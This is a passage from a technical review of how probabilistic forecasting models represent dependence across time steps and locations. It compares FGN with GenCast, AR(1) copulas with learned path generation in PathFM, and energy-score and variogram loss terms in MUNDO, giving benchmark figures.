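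The last stage of FGN's training complicates this argument, because multi-step CRPS gives some indirect information about spatial dependence. In that stage, FGN ran for up to eight steps on its own output, with the loss averaged over all of them. Tomorrow's weather in Paris depends on today's pattern over the whole region, so an unrealistic pattern at one step can worsen the marginals at later steps.

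To control for this, Alet and colleagues trained a smaller version on single steps only. They compared it with GenCast, a diffusion model of the same size that learns the joint distribution of each step directly. The single-step version had a better CRPS on more than 90% of targets and generally did better on summaries that depend on spatial patterns or on several variables. Its spatial dependence cannot have come from the score, so the remaining explanations are its architecture and the way it learns.

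The full model's average improvements over GenCast were as follows.

| Quantity scored with CRPS | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Each variable at each location | 6.5% |
| Averages over areas | 8.7% |
| Maxima over areas | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, computed from its two components | 4.8% |
| Difference in geopotential between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

The areas ranged from 120 to 3,828 km across. These pooled scores would be much worse if FGN treated locations as independent, because the average over thousands of grid cells would then have almost no forecast spread. For a normal distribution, this raises the average's expected CRPS by up to 41%. The pooled improvements are about the same size as the improvement at single locations, so they do not show that FGN models dependence better than GenCast.

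FGN's forecasts also contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh inside the network. Alet and colleagues suspect that the 32 random numbers constrain the output slightly too much and create false local correlations. Relying on the architecture for dependence carries this risk because single-step CRPS does not correct the wrong correlations it produces.

### Joining quantiles with a copula

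For models that already output quantiles, the remedy that takes the least compute is to add the dependence afterwards. The AR(1) copula in fps-bench comes from *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025). The method estimates ρ from the series' history, draws correlated normal numbers, converts each to a probability level and looks up the matching quantile. For example, draws of 1.0 and 0.7 for two neighbouring hours become the 84% quantile of the first hour and the 76% quantile of the second.

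Baron and colleagues compared the copula with sampling one step at a time, where each sampled value is fed back into the model. They used three foundation models and 10 paths per series on the M1, M3, M4 and Tourism forecasting datasets. The copula's variogram scores were generally comparable or better. On daily M4 data it was between 3.7 and 100 times as fast, because it needs only one run of the model for any number of paths. It often improved CRPS as well, especially at long horizons. They attribute this to early errors in step-by-step sampling, which grow as the model builds on them.

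Because the two methods produced different marginals, the variogram scores alone do not show which modeled dependence better. *PathFM* tests dependence more directly by keeping the forecast quantiles and the tail rule fixed. Replacing independence with the AR(1) copula raised path skill from 47.5% to 54.5% for TimesFM-3 and from 45.8% to 52.7% for Chronos-2. More flexible copulas did not do better. For TimesFM-3, a vine copula, which builds up the dependence from pairs of steps, reached 53.6%, and copying ranks from blocks of history reached 52.6%. This agrees with Choi and colleagues, who found that simple persistence accounts for most of the gain across time steps.

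### Generating whole paths

PathFM itself learns the dependence. It trains a network to transform random noise into complete paths for all variables, then compresses the many steps of that transformation into one or two. The last training stage adds marginal CRPS to the loss, but the model is still trained to match its earlier, slower version. That version already generates joint paths, so the marginal term can adjust the quantiles but isn't the only influence on the paths.

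To isolate the learned dependence, the researchers kept all 128 sampled values at each step and changed only how they combined into paths.

| How the same values were joined | Path skill |
|---|---|
| PathFM's own paths | 55.2% |
| AR(1) copula estimated from history | 53.2% |
| Independently | 46.7% |

The model's own paths were significantly better than the AR(1) paths, but the simple copula recovered about three quarters of the gain over independence.

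That advantage almost disappears against TimesFM-3, a different model with better quantiles. With 32 paths each, the larger version of PathFM had a path skill of 54.6%, compared with 54.5% for TimesFM-3 with the AR(1) copula, and the difference was not significant. PathFM's advantage was clearest with short histories. Given only 64 past values, it scored 43.4% against 40.3%, probably because ρ is hard to estimate from so few values.

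Models that generate paths do not always generate good ones. Toto-1.0 samples its own paths, but its path skill was only 24.6%, and its forecasts of the maximum were worse than the seasonal forecast's. Howard and Barnes's sea-level model also generated joint samples, but its variogram score was worse than climatology's.

### Adding a dependence term to the loss

Developers can also train on a score that responds to dependence, although the energy score may be too weak for this. In a short additional training run, adding the energy score to PathFM's final loss changed path skill by 0.002 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty. Adding the CRPS of the path's mean and maximum reduced path skill by 0.3 points. PathFM had already learned to generate joint paths by then, so neither result shows how a model trained with these losses from the start would perform.

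In *MUNDO*, Delefosse, Tavernier and colleagues (2026) trained their model with the energy score from the start. The model reconstructs detailed sequences from coarse records, such as hourly weather from daily averages. On some spatial data, training with the energy score alone produced too much fine-scale variation, even though the true distribution has the best expected energy score. A plausible explanation is that the score penalises errors in local dependence only slightly, so a network can come very close to the minimum while neighbouring cells are still too weakly dependent.

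Delefosse and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss in such cases. One option is a variogram penalty with p = 0.5 that compares grid cells one, two and four apart. It multiplies the errors of two different ensemble members instead of squaring the error of their average, which removes the small-ensemble bias towards excessive correlation. The other splits each map into waves of different lengths and applies CRPS to the result, which penalises too much or too little variation at any scale.

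They initially weighted the extra term to be about as large as the energy score. MUNDO generally outperformed the flow-based models they compared it with, but those comparisons also reflect its architecture, so they do not measure the effect of the extra term.
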